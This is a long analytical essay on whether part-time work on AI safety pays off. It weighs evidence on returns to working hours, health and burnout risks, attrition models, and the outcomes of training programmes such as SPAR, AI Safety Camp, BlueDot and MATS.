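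Hours could also change the spread. Suppose that full-timers have s = 2 and half-timers s = 1.8, because only full-timers can attempt the most ambitious projects. If half the hours also halve median impact, the half-timer's expected impact is 34% of the full-timer's. If the spreads are reversed, because a part-timer with a secure salary takes bigger risks, the share is 73%. The biophysics researcher's argument about slack amounts to a claim that part-timers have the wider spread. The result depends heavily on the spread, but these calculations aren't evidence of which group takes bigger risks.

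The reply's author thought that halving their own hours would more than halve their median impact, while doubling them would not double it. The upkeep example follows the same pattern. With 8 hours of upkeep and a power of 0.8, cutting hours by 20%, from 40 to 32, reduces output by 21%, but cutting them by half, to 20, reduces it by 54%. Someone who finds that a four-day week does little harm may therefore find that working half a week does much more.

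Under competition, a small cut in hours can mean a large loss. Another reply distinguished people who would win a prize anyway, people who would lose anyway, and people for whom the missing hours decide the result. Suppose the chances of belonging to these groups are 20%, 70% and 10%. Someone working full-time then wins 30% of the time and someone working reduced hours wins 20%, so the cut reduces the expected prize by a third. A candidate for a permanent academic post may be in this position. After getting the post, the same person can work on a neglected question with hardly any rivals.

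But coming first doesn't always benefit the world. If two groups are close to the same safety result, a researcher who works longer hours to finish first helps their own career but brings the result forward only slightly. Coming first matters more to the world if it gives the winner influence that the runner-up would have used badly.

### Habryka's case for increasing returns

In *Increasing returns to marginal effort are common* (November 2025), Oliver Habryka argued that each extra hour of work at Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit he runs, tends to be worth more than the last. He wrote the essay as a memo to his staff.

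His first reason is competition. If the best performer takes everything and the rivals are equally able, someone who stops just short of full effort gets nothing, and all the value comes from the final bit of work. He thinks almost every market rewards the best much more than the second best.

Habryka's other main reason is the time that coordination takes. If everyone in an organisation spends half an hour a week keeping up with each colleague, someone who joins an organisation of 80 takes up 40 hours of their colleagues' time each week. That is as much as the newcomer works, so hiring them gains nothing.

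This sum leaves out the time the newcomer spends keeping up with everyone else. If each of n people spends n/2 hours a week on coordination, the total is n²/2 hours, and one more person adds about n hours. With a 40-hour week, hiring therefore stops increasing the total time left for other work at about 40 people, and at 80 there is none left.

Sohaib Imran, a commenter, objected that time spent on coordination shouldn't grow with the square of the number of people, because each person speaks only once in a meeting. Neel Nanda replied that total staff time is what matters, and that a one-hour meeting of 40 people uses 40 hours of it. Nanda was right, because if n people each speak for x minutes, the meeting lasts nx minutes and uses n²x minutes of staff time. A commenter on a later version, *Increasing returns to effort are common*, thought the model understated the burden of coordination,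 because hiring adds the hours of a marginal employee while coordination uses up the hours of average ones.

Habryka then imagines a business with 400 employees in which an hour of effective work is worth $100. If everyone works 20 hours a week, half of a 40-hour week, coordination takes up all their time and the business produces nothing. The first 30 hours of each person's week produce about $300, the next 10 about $700 and the next 20 about $1,667.

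The formula $100 × (h − 20)²/h fits his figures closely. It gives a lower output than simply subtracting twenty hours for coordination, which would leave $1,000 of output from a 30-hour week and $2,000 from a 40-hour week. But a 20-hour week would produce nothing under either calculation.

Few AI safety organisations are close to that size. Habryka also calls his assumption naive, because large organisations split into departments so that people don't have to keep up with everyone. In a team of nine full-timers and one half-timer, spending half an hour on each colleague would take each person about five hours a week. The half-timer would have 15 hours left for other work, 43% of the 35 hours each full-timer would have.

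The loss is larger when a whole team works half-time. Twenty half-timers work the same 400 hours a week as ten full-timers, but each has to keep up with twice as many people. If that takes each half-timer ten hours a week and each full-timer five, the half-timers have 200 hours left for other work and the full-timers have 350. An organisation can therefore have good reason to refuse a policy of half-time posts even if it would lose little by letting one person work half-time.

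Habryka concludes that people who can choose when to work hard produce more by going to extremes, such as working very intensely in their twenties and thirties and very little later. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who estimated that a good programmer in a start-up could be 36 times as productive as in a corporate job. Graham multiplied four guesses: twice the hours, three times the output per hour, a doubling from having no middle manager, and a tripling from being cleverer than the job requires. Only the first factor comes from working longer. Graham also said he was describing an extreme case, in which people work hard enough to endanger their health.

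Habryka lists situations in which returns usually diminish:

- The work needs little coordination and takes time away from work that needs more.
- Distribution is expensive, and better quality brings a less than proportional reward.
- The project needs less and less of what the person supplies, and the person can't switch to whatever is holding it back.
- The person gets something from the project, such as money, that matters less to them the more they have.

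He adds that his own staff will often do best to put only modest effort into a project, and should use quiet periods to rest and explore.

Habryka also warns his staff that his own interest as their boss gives him many reasons to conclude that they should give more to the organisation. He tells them to beware of anyone who urges them to drop their other responsibilities for a particular project. He would support employees who spent two or three weeks a year trying out work elsewhere. He thinks finding the right work matters even more than working hard at it.

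His argument, if correct, is a reason not to split a week between two demanding jobs. Suppose each job needs eight hours of upkeep a week. Someone who spends 20 hours on each has 24 productive hours, while someone who spends 40 hours on one has 32. A doctor whose medical work also has increasing returns would lose more than half the value of that work by giving half the week to AI safety. The doctor should probably choose one or the other, though the argument doesn't show which.

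### Jobs that pay extra for long hours

Pay gives some evidence about which jobs have increasing returns to hours, because employers have little reason to pay more per hour for a long week unless those hours are worth more to them. In *A Grand Gender Convergence*, Claudia Goldin (2014) used American earnings data and attributed much of the remaining pay gap between women and men with similar qualifications to occupations that pay disproportionately for long or particular hours.

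In her model, λ is the fraction of full-time hours a person works, k is output per unit of time, and δ is the penalty for being absent too much. The person produces λk if λ is above some threshold and λk(1 − δ) if it is below. If δ were 20%, an invented figure, someone working half-time and below the threshold would produce 40% as much as a full-timer.

Part-time work pays less per hour when nobody else can easily take over from the worker. A client may want the person who knows the case, and colleagues may exchange information in a meeting that the part-timer misses. Passing on that knowledge can take time, which makes each of the part-timer's hours worth less to the employer. Pay would be proportional to hours if workers were perfect substitutes and handovers took no time.

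Goldin measured this with an elasticity, the percentage by which earnings rise when hours rise by 1%. A value above one means longer hours bring higher pay per hour. Among about 95 highly paid occupations, she found elasticities above one in law and in almost half of the business occupations. Actuaries were the only occupation in science and technology with an elasticity above one.

Goldin's figures for lawyers come from people who graduated from the University of Michigan's law school between 1982 and 1991. Fifteen years after graduation, the elasticity of pay with respect to hours was 1.34, which would give a lawyer on half the hours about 40% of the pay. It fell to 1.16 when she took account of time in the current job, career breaks and earlier part-time work. Five years after graduation it was 0.76, so the extra reward for long hours appeared later in the career.

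Pharmacists' pay, in contrast, is almost proportional to their hours. Drugs and procedures have become more standardised, and shared computer records let one pharmacist take over from another in the middle of serving a customer. More than 40% of female pharmacists with children work part-time from their early thirties to about fifty. An AI safety organisation could make half-time posts more productive with similar methods, such as keeping good written records and dividing projects clearly.

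The comparison of occupations covers only people who work at least 35 hours a week, so it is better evidence about the difference between 40 hours and 60 than about half-time work. Working long hours can also help someone win one of a few senior posts without making the work itself more valuable. Goldin notes that other economists have asked whether employers use long hours to screen staff. If so, pay would exaggerate how much returns increase with hours. *Nonlinear Occupations and Female Labor Supply Over Time* reports that both the share of people in jobs that reward long hours disproportionately and the extra pay those jobs offer have risen over four decades.

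### Which AI safety work suits a half week?

Goldin's results suggest asking how easily someone else could take over the work, and the upkeep example suggests asking how much reading and coordination the job requires. The table applies both questions to common kinds of AI safety work. Its entries are judgements based on the theory, not measurements.

| Kind of work | Likely result of half the hours |
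|---|---|
| Research on one's own agenda | Less than half |
| A well-defined research or software task | About half |
| Operations | About half for scheduled tasks, less for on-call work |
| Policy | Less than half while decisions are near |
| Writing | About half, or more if the subject changes slowly |
| Reviewing grants or papers | About half |
| Advising | More than half, for someone who already has the expertise |

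Research is the hardest kind of work to judge, because the evidence is mixed. Contributors to the forum discussion expected cutting-edge researchers to suffer from being less immersed in their work, yet Goldin found that pay in science and technology rarely rises faster than hours. The difference may come from the kind of research. The scientists and engineers in her data tended to have specific projects with limited discretion, which makes it easier for one person to replace another. Someone who develops their own research agenda has nobody to continue it on their days off. Someone who wants to do research half-time would probably do better to take on a separate experiment or tool than to help direct a large programme.

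In operations, a bookkeeper can do the accounts on two fixed days. An office manager whom colleagues need whenever something breaks has less choice of hours, and if two half-timers share the job, the second has to know everything the first has promised. One contributor to the forum discussion expected the value of generalist staff's work to fall by a smaller proportion than their hours, because they can drop their least useful tasks. This is plausible if those tasks can go undone, and less so if a colleague has to do them.

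Policy work depends on contacts and timing. A legislator's office may want comments on a draft by tomorrow, and an adviser who is at another job until Thursday will miss the deadline. At other times, background research for a policy paper is much like other writing. Someone with some control over their schedule could work half-time for most of the year and full-time when a bill is moving through the legislature.

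Writers need few colleagues and can publish their best ideas first. Someone who explains basic arguments about AI risk can work ten hours a week without falling far behind. But a part-time writer who comments on the latest models has to read about as much as a full-time analyst, which leaves less time to write.

Applications can be reviewed separately, so a half-timer can assess half as many with little loss on each. Running a fund is harder to divide. EA Funds, which makes grants on several causes, said in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* that important things slip without full-time attention, and that some applicants had waited too long when its capacity was stretched. Those delays may have come from too few total hours rather than from part-time work itself. In August 2026, EA Funds launched a fund for AI projects with a full-time team (*EA Funds is launching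 the Transformative AI Fund*). Some managers of the fund this one replaced plan to continue making grants part-time elsewhere, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

Advising has the most steeply diminishing returns. An experienced security engineer can tell a small AI safety group about its worst security weaknesses in an afternoon, and a second afternoon will probably turn up less serious ones. The engineer's main job also keeps their knowledge current. If they left it to advise full-time, they would have to find enough groups that needed advice, and their knowledge might slowly go out of date.

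## How do working hours affect output, health and how long people last?

The examples so far used invented curves to relate hours to output. Economists have estimated real ones, mostly in jobs where each worker's output is counted, and epidemiologists have studied how long working weeks affect the heart and brain. Few of the people in these studies did research or policy work, so applying the results to AI safety takes some care.

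### Munitions factories and a call centre

In 1914 the British government suspended its limits on hours in factories that made war supplies, and weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common. When people began to doubt that this was wise, the government set up a committee on the health of munitions workers, whose investigators collected figures on hours and output. Pencavel (2014) fitted curves to these figures in *The Productivity of Working Hours*.

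His main data set consists of 122 weekly averages from a large factory in the English Midlands. It covers about 100 women on moderately heavy work, 40 women on light work, 56 men on heavy work and 15 youths. Their average hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week. Most earned a fixed sum per item, so the factory kept good records of output. The workers didn't know researchers would read those records.

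Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. After that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. The table shows approximate values for a curve of this shape, with output at 40 hours set to 100.

| Weekly hours | Weekly output | Value of one more hour, compared with an hour in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 100% |
| 48 | 120 | 100% |
| 56 | 136 | 50% |
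| 60 | 139 | 21% |
| 63 | 140 | 0% |
| 70 | 136 | Below zero |

A day of rest also helped. Output was about 10% lower in weeks when people worked on Sunday than in weeks with the same total hours but no Sunday work. Pencavel estimates that 48 hours over six days produced slightly more than 70 hours over seven.

The 49-hour threshold isn't universal. Pencavel also had figures for 43 individual women who cut heavy shell forgings to length, and their output stayed roughly proportional to hours across the range from 25 to 63. He concludes that how output changes with hours varies across workers and kinds of work.

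The straight part of the curve is the most useful for someone choosing between part-time and full-time work. In these factories, people who worked 25 hours made no more per hour than people who worked 45. Fatigue therefore gave these workers no reason to prefer 20 hours to 40, though it is a good reason not to go from 50 to 65.

The data cover a few hundred people doing physical work in wartime, when patriotism may have hidden some of the fatigue. Anyone too ill to work dropped out of the averages, which could make long weeks look less harmful than they were. The law also stopped workers from switching to another munitions employer without permission, so the figures can't show how many would otherwise have left. In a later study of munition workers, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, Pencavel (2016) found that a long week could also reduce output in the following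 weeks, because people hadn't had time to recover.

Collewet and Sauermann (2017), in *Working Hours and Productivity*, followed 332 agents at a Dutch mobile phone company's call centre over 33,123 working days between 2008 and the start of 2010. A planning department set the agents' hours from forecasts of customer demand, so the agents had little control over which days were long. This let the economists compare the same person on longer and shorter days.

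When an agent's hours rose by 1%, the number of calls they answered rose by only 0.9%. If the same relationship held for a much larger change, someone working half the hours would answer 54% as many calls. A factory study from 1920 gives a similar result. Hourly output rose by 11.5% when shifts fell from eight hours to four, so a four-hour shift produced 56% as much as an eight-hour one. Lynette Bye, who coaches people trying to do as much good as they can, reports this figure in her review *How Long Can People Usefully Work?*

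Most of the call agents worked part-time. They spent about 24 hours a week at the workplace, 17.7 of them on calls. Collewet and Sauermann suspect that full-timers would tire more. They found that the effect was weaker from week to week than from day to day, probably because people recover overnight. It was stronger among agents in their first year, perhaps because experience makes the work less tiring or because people who tire easily quit sooner.

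Two other results make shorter hours look less attractive. Agents gave slightly better service on longer days, when fewer customers had to ring back. The fatigue effect also disappeared when the economists counted all the time an agent spent at the workplace, including breaks. By that measure, agents who spent half as much time at work handled about half as many calls.

Neither job is much like research. A call agent gets the next call automatically, while a researcher has to decide what to do next, and a tired researcher may lose a month to a bad decision that a rested one would have avoided. That would make fatigue more harmful in research than in a call centre. But researchers, unlike machine operators, can switch to easier tasks when they are tired, which would make it less harmful. The results probably apply best to AI safety work that comes in separate, similar pieces, such as checking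 data or processing applications.

Bye found one set of figures on mental work, from a study of 1,114 chief executives who worked 52 hours a week on average. Those who worked 10% longer ran companies that were 3.3% more productive. This doesn't show that the longer hours caused the difference, since a thriving company may give its chief executive more to do.

### The four-day-week trials

In July 2025 Fan, Schor and colleagues published the largest study so far of a shorter working week, *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers’ Well-Being*. They surveyed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries before and after a six-month trial. The organisations first reorganised work to make it more efficient, then reduced hours without cutting pay.

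Compared with staff at 12 companies that kept their usual hours, employees who moved to a four-day week reported less burnout, more job satisfaction, and better physical and mental health. According to the Science Media Centre's *Global study finds 4-day work week linked to improved wellbeing*, most of the improvement came from better sleep, less fatigue and a greater ability to do the work.

soon.works' *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?* reports that the average week fell from 39.2 hours before the trial to 34.0 after it, a cut of 13% rather than the 20% that "four-day week" suggests. Hours at the comparison companies hardly changed.

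The journal had rejected an earlier version of the paper in March 2024, then reconsidered after an appeal. The main complaint, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review File*, was that this version had no control group. The 12 comparison companies in the published study address that complaint, but other problems remain. The organisations volunteered, and HealthDay reports that the researchers accept the organisations may have cared more about their staff from the start. The employees rated their own health, and anyone who wanted to keep the extra day off had a reason to give good ratings. One reviewer also doubted that working more cleverly could make up for eight lost hours, especially in jobs such as health care.

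The trials provide little evidence about output. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* notes that the researchers did not analyse productivity across whole companies. Even if output held up, the reason might be the reorganisation of work, such as cancelling useless meetings, which an organisation could also do with a five-day week.

*Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week*, a plan for another study, distinguishes shorter hours on full pay from part-time work, in which pay falls along with hours. Someone who cuts their AI safety work from five days a week to two and a half also has to live on half the salary, and money worries could cancel out some of the health benefit.

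Someone who moves to a four-day week and gives the fifth day to AI safety still works five days, so they don't get the same rest as someone who takes the day off. The gains in the four-day-week trials came largely from better sleep and less fatigue. People who split their week this way may enjoy the change of subject, but the trials didn't test that.

*Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of similar experiments, describes an Icelandic programme in which about 2,500 people in offices, schools, hospitals and other workplaces went from 40 hours a week to 35 or 36. They reported less stress and better health, but the analysis apparently didn't adjust for other differences between them and the comparison group of 354 people. This programme and the four-day-week trials offer some evidence that a modest cut to a full-time week makes people feel better,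 but neither tested a 20-hour week.

### Health risks of 55 hours or more

The World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Labour Organization (ILO) estimated how many people die because of long working weeks. Their study, *Global, regional, and national burdens of ischemic heart disease and stroke* (Pega, Náfrádi and colleagues, 2021), combined surveys of working hours from 154 countries with reviews of earlier health studies. The table gives each group's risk relative to people who work 35 to 40 hours a week, so 1.17 means a 17% higher risk. The ranges in brackets show the statistical uncertainty.

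| Weekly hours | Ischaemic heart disease | Stroke |
|---|---|---|
| 41–48 | 0.99 (0.88–1.12) | 1.04 (0.94–1.14) |
| 49–54 | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) | 1.13 (1.00–1.28) |
| 55 or more | 1.17 (1.05–1.31) | 1.35 (1.13–1.61) |

The experts who reviewed the studies found sufficient evidence of harm only at 55 or more hours a week. Pega and colleagues estimated that 488 million people worked that much in 2016 and that 745,194 people died from heart disease or stroke as a result.

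The increase in one person's risk depends on their starting risk. For someone with a hypothetical 1% chance of a stroke in the next ten years, a relative risk of 1.35 raises that chance to 1.35%, or about one extra stroke for every 290 such people. This is a serious harm across a large workforce, but it may not change one young person's decision.

It is also unclear whether the heart risk applies to people in professional jobs. The editorial *Working hours and cardiovascular disease* (Rugulies, 2024) describes a dispute over the WHO and ILO findings. Rugulies worked on the estimates himself but presents the critics' arguments fairly. The critics thought the studies hadn't fully accounted for other differences between people who work long and normal hours, and that the heart risk might be limited to workers of low socioeconomic position.

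A Danish study of 145,861 workers fits that suspicion. Overall, people who worked more than 48 hours a week had no clear increase in heart disease (relative risk 1.07, range 0.94 to 1.21). The relative risk was 1.27 among workers of low socioeconomic position, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Danish and French researchers both found a higher risk of strokes that involve bleeding. The Danish researchers did not find a higher risk of stroke in general, and the French researchers did not find one for strokes caused by a blocked vessel. Rugulies suggests that what people do at work may matter as well as how many hours they work.

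An AI safety researcher with a good salary and a flexible schedule may therefore face less danger than the averages imply. There is less reason to expect a health benefit from working under 40 hours. One reviewer of the four-day-week paper noted that a large European study had linked long hours to only 9 of 50 health conditions, with weaker evidence for weeks just above 40 hours. The reviewer thought it unclear whether cutting a 40-hour week to 30–35 hours affects health or lifespan at all.

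### Part-time work on top of a full-time job

Someone who spends 15 hours a week on AI safety on top of a 40-hour job works 55 hours a week. The WHO and ILO surveys included hours from second jobs. Voluntary unpaid work may be less stressful than paid overtime, but it still takes time from sleep and exercise.

The munitions curve gives a rough estimate of how much AI safety work a person could produce on top of a job. If all the extra fatigue affects the AI safety work, because it comes at the end of the day, 20 hours of it after a 40-hour job would produce as much as about 16 ordinary hours. After a 48-hour job, the same 20 hours would produce as much as about 7. If the job suffers too, the employer bears part of the lost output, and the person may be more likely to lose the job.

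Hours in the main job therefore matter as much as hours of AI safety work. A lawyer who works 55 hours a week and adds 10 is in a worse position than a teacher who works 30 and adds 20, though the teacher gives AI safety twice as much time.

### Forty hours or sixty

Bye read the research because her clients wanted to know how much they could work before the extra hours became useless. She guesses that the value of an hour falls steeply at around 40 to 50 hours a week, and that total output starts to fall between 50 and 70. She calls her article "the blog equivalent of a null finding" and stresses that her guess rests on two sets of data, one on the wartime factories and one on the chief executives.

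Newport's limit of about four hours of deep work a day has weak support. Bye traced it to a 1993 paper on deliberate practice, and recommends Elizabeth Van Nostrand's check of that paper's sources. Many of those sources were very small studies of monotonous tasks, such as responding to lights or memorising digits. Bye puts more trust in the productive people she spoke to, who commonly reported three to five hours a day of intense work on their main priority, plus several hours of easier work.

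The evidence for spreading out study is better, which matters to anyone who has to learn the field first. In one experiment, postmen who practised typing for one hour a day learned the keyboard in 34.9 hours, while those who practised for four hours a day needed 49.7. The slower schedule took 30% fewer hours, but 35 days instead of 12. In an analysis of many such studies, the average benefit of spacing was about 15%. A person with a job could use this to prepare for AI safety work in the evenings, if they have enough months. It is unclear whether the result extends from memorising material to learning how to do research.

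A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with Bye that the research is weak, and used this to argue that many people should try 60-hour weeks. The contributor was even more sceptical of the factory studies, because some of the people behind them wanted to prove that workers needed shorter hours. The contributor argued that the habits of very successful people are a better guide than weak research, and that many of them work long hours, with chief executives often working more than 50 hours a week.

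The contributor also argued that working extra hours early in a career brings benefits later, because people learn faster. They added that the fear of burnout may be exaggerated if most of a person's expected impact comes from a small chance of exceptional success. Someone in the top 1% might achieve a hundred times as much as someone in the top 10%.

Stories about successful people can't show how risky long hours are, because they leave out the people who worked just as hard and then collapsed or failed. Burnout matters even to someone pursuing a small chance of exceptional success, because burning out halfway through a project loses that chance along with the ordinary results. If longer hours carry a 30% chance of burning out first, they have to raise the chance of exceptional success among those who last by a relative 43% just to keep the overall chance the same.

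The people quoted in the forum post didn't all support its conclusion. Graham said he could do about five hours a day of the harder kinds of writing or programming, but could work nearly all the time while running a start-up. MacAskill guessed that the first three hours of an eight-hour day produce two thirds of its value, and doubted that going from eight hours to ten adds anything in the long term. Karnofsky thought that people can often gain at most around 25% by working harder, and that much larger gains have to come from choosing what to skip. The contributor accepted that the experiment is less promising for researchers than for people in operations, entrepreneurship or community-building.

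Some of the disagreement may come from counting working hours differently. Niel Bowerman of 80,000 Hours said that 45 to 60 hours in the office came to about 35 to 40 hours of tracked work once he left out breaks and conversation. The call agents spent about three quarters of their time at the workplace on calls. A successful person's "60-hour week" may therefore include little more concentrated work than a well-organised 45-hour week.

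One reader of the post thought the advice suited only people who had found 38 hours comfortable for at least two years, had no history of mood disorders, and cared far more about their impact than about friends or family. Similarly, Bye knows people who regularly do 8 to 12 hours of focused work a day, but most of them are chronically stressed. She isn't sure whether the work causes the stress or stressed people work more to cope with it.

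Both writers recommend that people experiment on themselves. Someone who works 60 hours a week for a month and counts what they finish can learn whether they get more done, but not whether they could keep going for three years.

### Burnout

Burnout is a lasting response to chronic stress at work. The psychologist Christina Maslach, one of the first to study it, divided it into exhaustion, depersonalisation (a detached attitude to the people one works with) and a loss of the sense of accomplishment. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires, which differ in what they cover. The four-day-week trials used seven questions from the Copenhagen Burnout Inventory, and a reviewer suspected that these mainly measured exhaustion. If so, a well-rested person who has stopped believing in the work might still get a low burnout score.

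The job demands–resources model is a common explanation of burnout. *Evaluation of a Reduced Work Schedule and Housing Authority Employee Wellbeing* uses it to describe the strain on public housing workers. Demands include workload, time pressure and having to hide one's feelings. Resources include control over the work, support from colleagues and opportunities to recover. Wellbeing suffers when demands exceed resources for a long time.

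If the model is right, hours alone are a poor predictor of how well someone copes. A researcher with a secure post and good colleagues may cope with 50 hours a week, while a volunteer who works alone at night, after a job they dislike, may not cope with 45. The volunteer can often reduce the strain without giving up any AI safety work, for example by joining a group or moving a deadline. Believing that a catastrophe is near may also be a demand, because it makes any rest feel like a failure.

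In the four-day-week trials, the employees whose hours fell most also reported the largest improvements, which fits the model. But reviewers asked why some people's hours hadn't fallen at all when their whole organisation was supposed to be working less. If those people had unusually demanding jobs, that might explain why they felt worse.

None of these studies tracked how long people took to recover from burnout, and none measured burnout specifically among activists, academics or AI safety workers. Bye's clients are the closest group, but her account of them is informal. Anyone planning an intense few years has to guess both the chance of burning out and how long recovery would take.

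We can still calculate how large a risk must be to justify a precaution. The forum contributor who added up the results of a four-hour day thought an extra two-week holiday was sensible to avoid burnout. At twenty hours a week, the holiday takes 40 hours of working time. If burnout would mean losing a sixteen-week term, or 320 hours, the holiday must lower the chance of burnout by at least 12.5 percentage points to save as many hours, on average, as it takes. If burnout would mean losing a year of 48 working weeks, a reduction of about 4 points is enough.

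### A faster pace or a longer stay

The formula for total value assumed that people work for a fixed number of years, T, and then stop. In reality nobody knows the date in advance. A simple alternative is to assume that a person has the same chance of leaving at every moment, with a yearly exit rate r. The chance that they are still working after t years is then e^(−rt). If they produce q a year while they work, their expected output over a window of W years is

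q(1 − e^(−rW))/r

The figures in this example are invented. Someone who works 40 hours a week produces 1 unit of output a year and has an exit rate of 0.05, so about 5% of such people leave in the first year. Someone who works 60 hours produces 1.25 units, in line with Karnofsky's guess, and has an exit rate of 0.20, so about 18% leave in the first year.

| Length of the window | Expected output at 40 hours | Expected output at 60 hours |
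|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.98 | 1.13 |
| 2 years | 1.90 | 2.06 |
| 3.2 years | 2.96 | 2.95 |
| 5 years | 4.42 | 3.95 |
| 10 years | 7.87 | 5.40 |

A 60-hour week produces more in total than a 40-hour week over periods shorter than about 3.2 years, but less over longer ones. After five years, 78% of the people on 40 hours are still working, compared with only 37% of those on 60.

The exit rate matters more here than the extra output. On the munitions curve, a 60-hour week produces 39% more than a 40-hour week, rather than 25% more, and using that figure moves the tie to about 4.9 years. Keeping the 25% but halving the long week's exit rate to 0.10 moves the tie to just over ten years. Someone considering a 60-hour week should therefore think at least as hard about whether they can last as about how much more they will get done.

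People can also change their hours as they go. In a five-year window, someone who works 40 hours a week for three and a half years and then 60 for the last eighteen months produces 4.57 units on average, more than with either constant schedule. In the opposite order, they produce only 4.00. The order matters because someone who burns out early loses years of work, far more than someone who burns out near the end. Saving the effort for the end requires some idea of when the window will close, and nobody can predict that with much confidence.

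The model's largest omission is recovery. It treats everyone who leaves as gone for good, but people can rest and come back. If they return to the same job and hours, as productive as before, then over a long career the 60-hour week does better when the average absence is shorter than about 1.8 years. Otherwise the 40-hour week does. The missing evidence on recovery could therefore reverse the model's long-run result.

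The model also leaves out experience, which would favour people who stay, and the months when someone is close to burning out and produces little. It doesn't include the extra work a departure creates for colleagues, who may have to finish the project and train a replacement. However, some people who leave take other useful jobs, which makes their departure less of a loss.

The same formula can test whether half-time workers make up for lower output by lasting longer. A half-timer who produces half as much as a full-timer and never leaves will produce more in total over five years only if more than 27% of full-timers leave each year. Over ten years, the threshold is about 15%. If 5% leave each year, as in the example, the full-timer stays ahead for almost 32 years.

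The half-timer's low exit rate also depends on the rest of their week being fairly light. Someone who does 20 hours of AI safety work on top of a 40-hour job may produce half as much as a full-timer but leave at the rate of someone working 60 hours a week. With the same invented figures, they would produce 1.58 units over five years, compared with 2.5 for a half-timer who had no other job and never left.

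## What has part-time work on AI safety achieved?

The best records of part-time AI safety work come from programmes that train newcomers for a few hours a week. The organisers count participants, papers and later jobs, partly to persuade funders, so they have a reason to present the results favourably. Hardly anyone counts the people who work alone in the evenings.

### Research programmes

SPAR, the largest of these programmes, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers online. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, and each round ends with an event that AI safety organisations attend. Its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects and didn't require research experience.

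Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that runs SPAR, searched for former participants who now work full-time on AI safety and found about 80. An AI agent did the first search, then staff checked each person and counted only those at organisations that met a fairly high standard. The 80 come from all of Kairos's programmes, which include SPAR and support for university groups. In a job advert, Kairos said it had trained more than 1,000 people, which suggests that at most about 8% have moved into full-time roles. The share may rise, because the programmes have grown quickly and many participants joined recently.

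Kairos thinks it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of these moves. Many of the 80 had done no other AI safety programme, and surveys taken before and after the programmes also support this view. But someone keen enough to apply to SPAR might have found another way into the field.

Kairos estimates that the most promising participants now start useful work within about five to nine months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. It attributes the change mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, which has led some people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. For SPAR, "most promising" means roughly the top tenth of mentees, so the typical mentee will probably take longer.

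SPAR's autumn 2025 round had 309 mentees on 80 research projects, according to Kairos. At 5 to 20 hours a week for 13 weeks, they would have worked between 20,000 and 80,000 hours in total, or roughly 10 to 40 FTE-years. That is a lot for a field of about 1,100 FTE, though mentees spend much of the time learning. ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, have accepted some SPAR papers. Mentors share the credit for those papers, and the acceptances don't show how many projects came to nothing.

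AI Safety Camp is an older online programme with a similar format. It expects participants to work ten hours a week on a team project and join weekly meetings. A camp lasts about three months, so each person gives it around 130 hours. AI Safety Camp says its ninth camp had 130 participants in 26 projects. AI Safety Camp (2025) reported that the tenth, which ran from January to April 2025, led to papers, resources for other researchers and some moves into full-time work.

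AI Safety Camp reports that its alumni have, in total, taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organisations. The organisers count only the jobs they know about. Even so, a single camp had 130 participants, so 43 must be a fairly small share of all participants.

AI Safety Camp lists eleven projects that began at the camp and went on to receive about $1.4 million in grants in total. Two of them received about two thirds of the money, so the average is a poor guide to what a funder or participant can expect. One alumnus, Ariel Gil, works at the AI Standards Lab, which started as a camp project. Gil guesses that, without the camp, getting a full-time job in the field would have taken at least another year and the European Union's draft AI standards would be a lot weaker.

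The camp's organisers also believe that jobs at OpenAI do more harm than good, and they have serious concerns about jobs at other companies trying to build AGI. Their list of alumni positions includes jobs at such companies, so by their own standards the number of jobs overstates the good the camp has done.

Apart Research runs weekend events, which take much less time. There seems to be no comparable count of how many attendees went on to work in the field.

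### BlueDot's courses

BlueDot Impact runs free online courses that take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several. More than 10,000 people have taken them, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*. BlueDot also claims that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define such a role, and the 25% isn't a rate of entry into AI safety. A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500 people, more than twice McAleese's 2025 count of the whole AI safety field. Some graduates work on biosecurity, which BlueDot also teaches, and BlueDot may count only people who finish a course as graduates.

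BlueDot has published much better figures for one early course. In 2022, BlueDot offered places to 342 of 450 applicants. About two years later, it looked up what those 342 people were doing and sent them a survey. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 18 of them worked on AI safety at the start and 123 worked on it roughly full-time at the follow-up. The increase of 105 is about 32% of the people who weren't already in the field.

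Of the 105, 85 had planned to enter the field anyway, and BlueDot believes the course helped them find good roles sooner. The other 20 had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied. BlueDot thinks most of them would not be in the field without the course, though its conclusion counts all 20. If we count all 20, the course changed the careers of about 6% of the people who weren't already in the field. At £440 a student, that is roughly £7,500 for each extra person, which is cheap compared with a year's salary.

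BlueDot didn't know in 2022 which students did the reading or came to the discussions, so it can't tell whether those who took part fully were more likely to change career than those who dropped out. If they weren't, the course itself probably mattered less than the students' wish to take it.

### Comparison with a full-time programme

MATS, a fellowship with very low acceptance rates, runs full-time for 12 weeks and pays fellows a $15,000 stipend. It reports that 446 fellows have taken part over four years and co-written more than 150 papers, and that about 80% of alumni now work directly on AI safety or security.

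| Programme | Time required | Participants | Later in AI safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos, all programmes | 5–20 hours a week for three months (SPAR) | Over 1,000 | About 80 |
| AI Safety Camp | 10 hours a week for about three months | 130 in the ninth camp alone | 43 known jobs from all camps |
| BlueDot's 2022 course | 25–40 hours in total (current courses) | 342 | 123, up from 18 |
| MATS | Full time for 12 weeks | 446 | About 80% |

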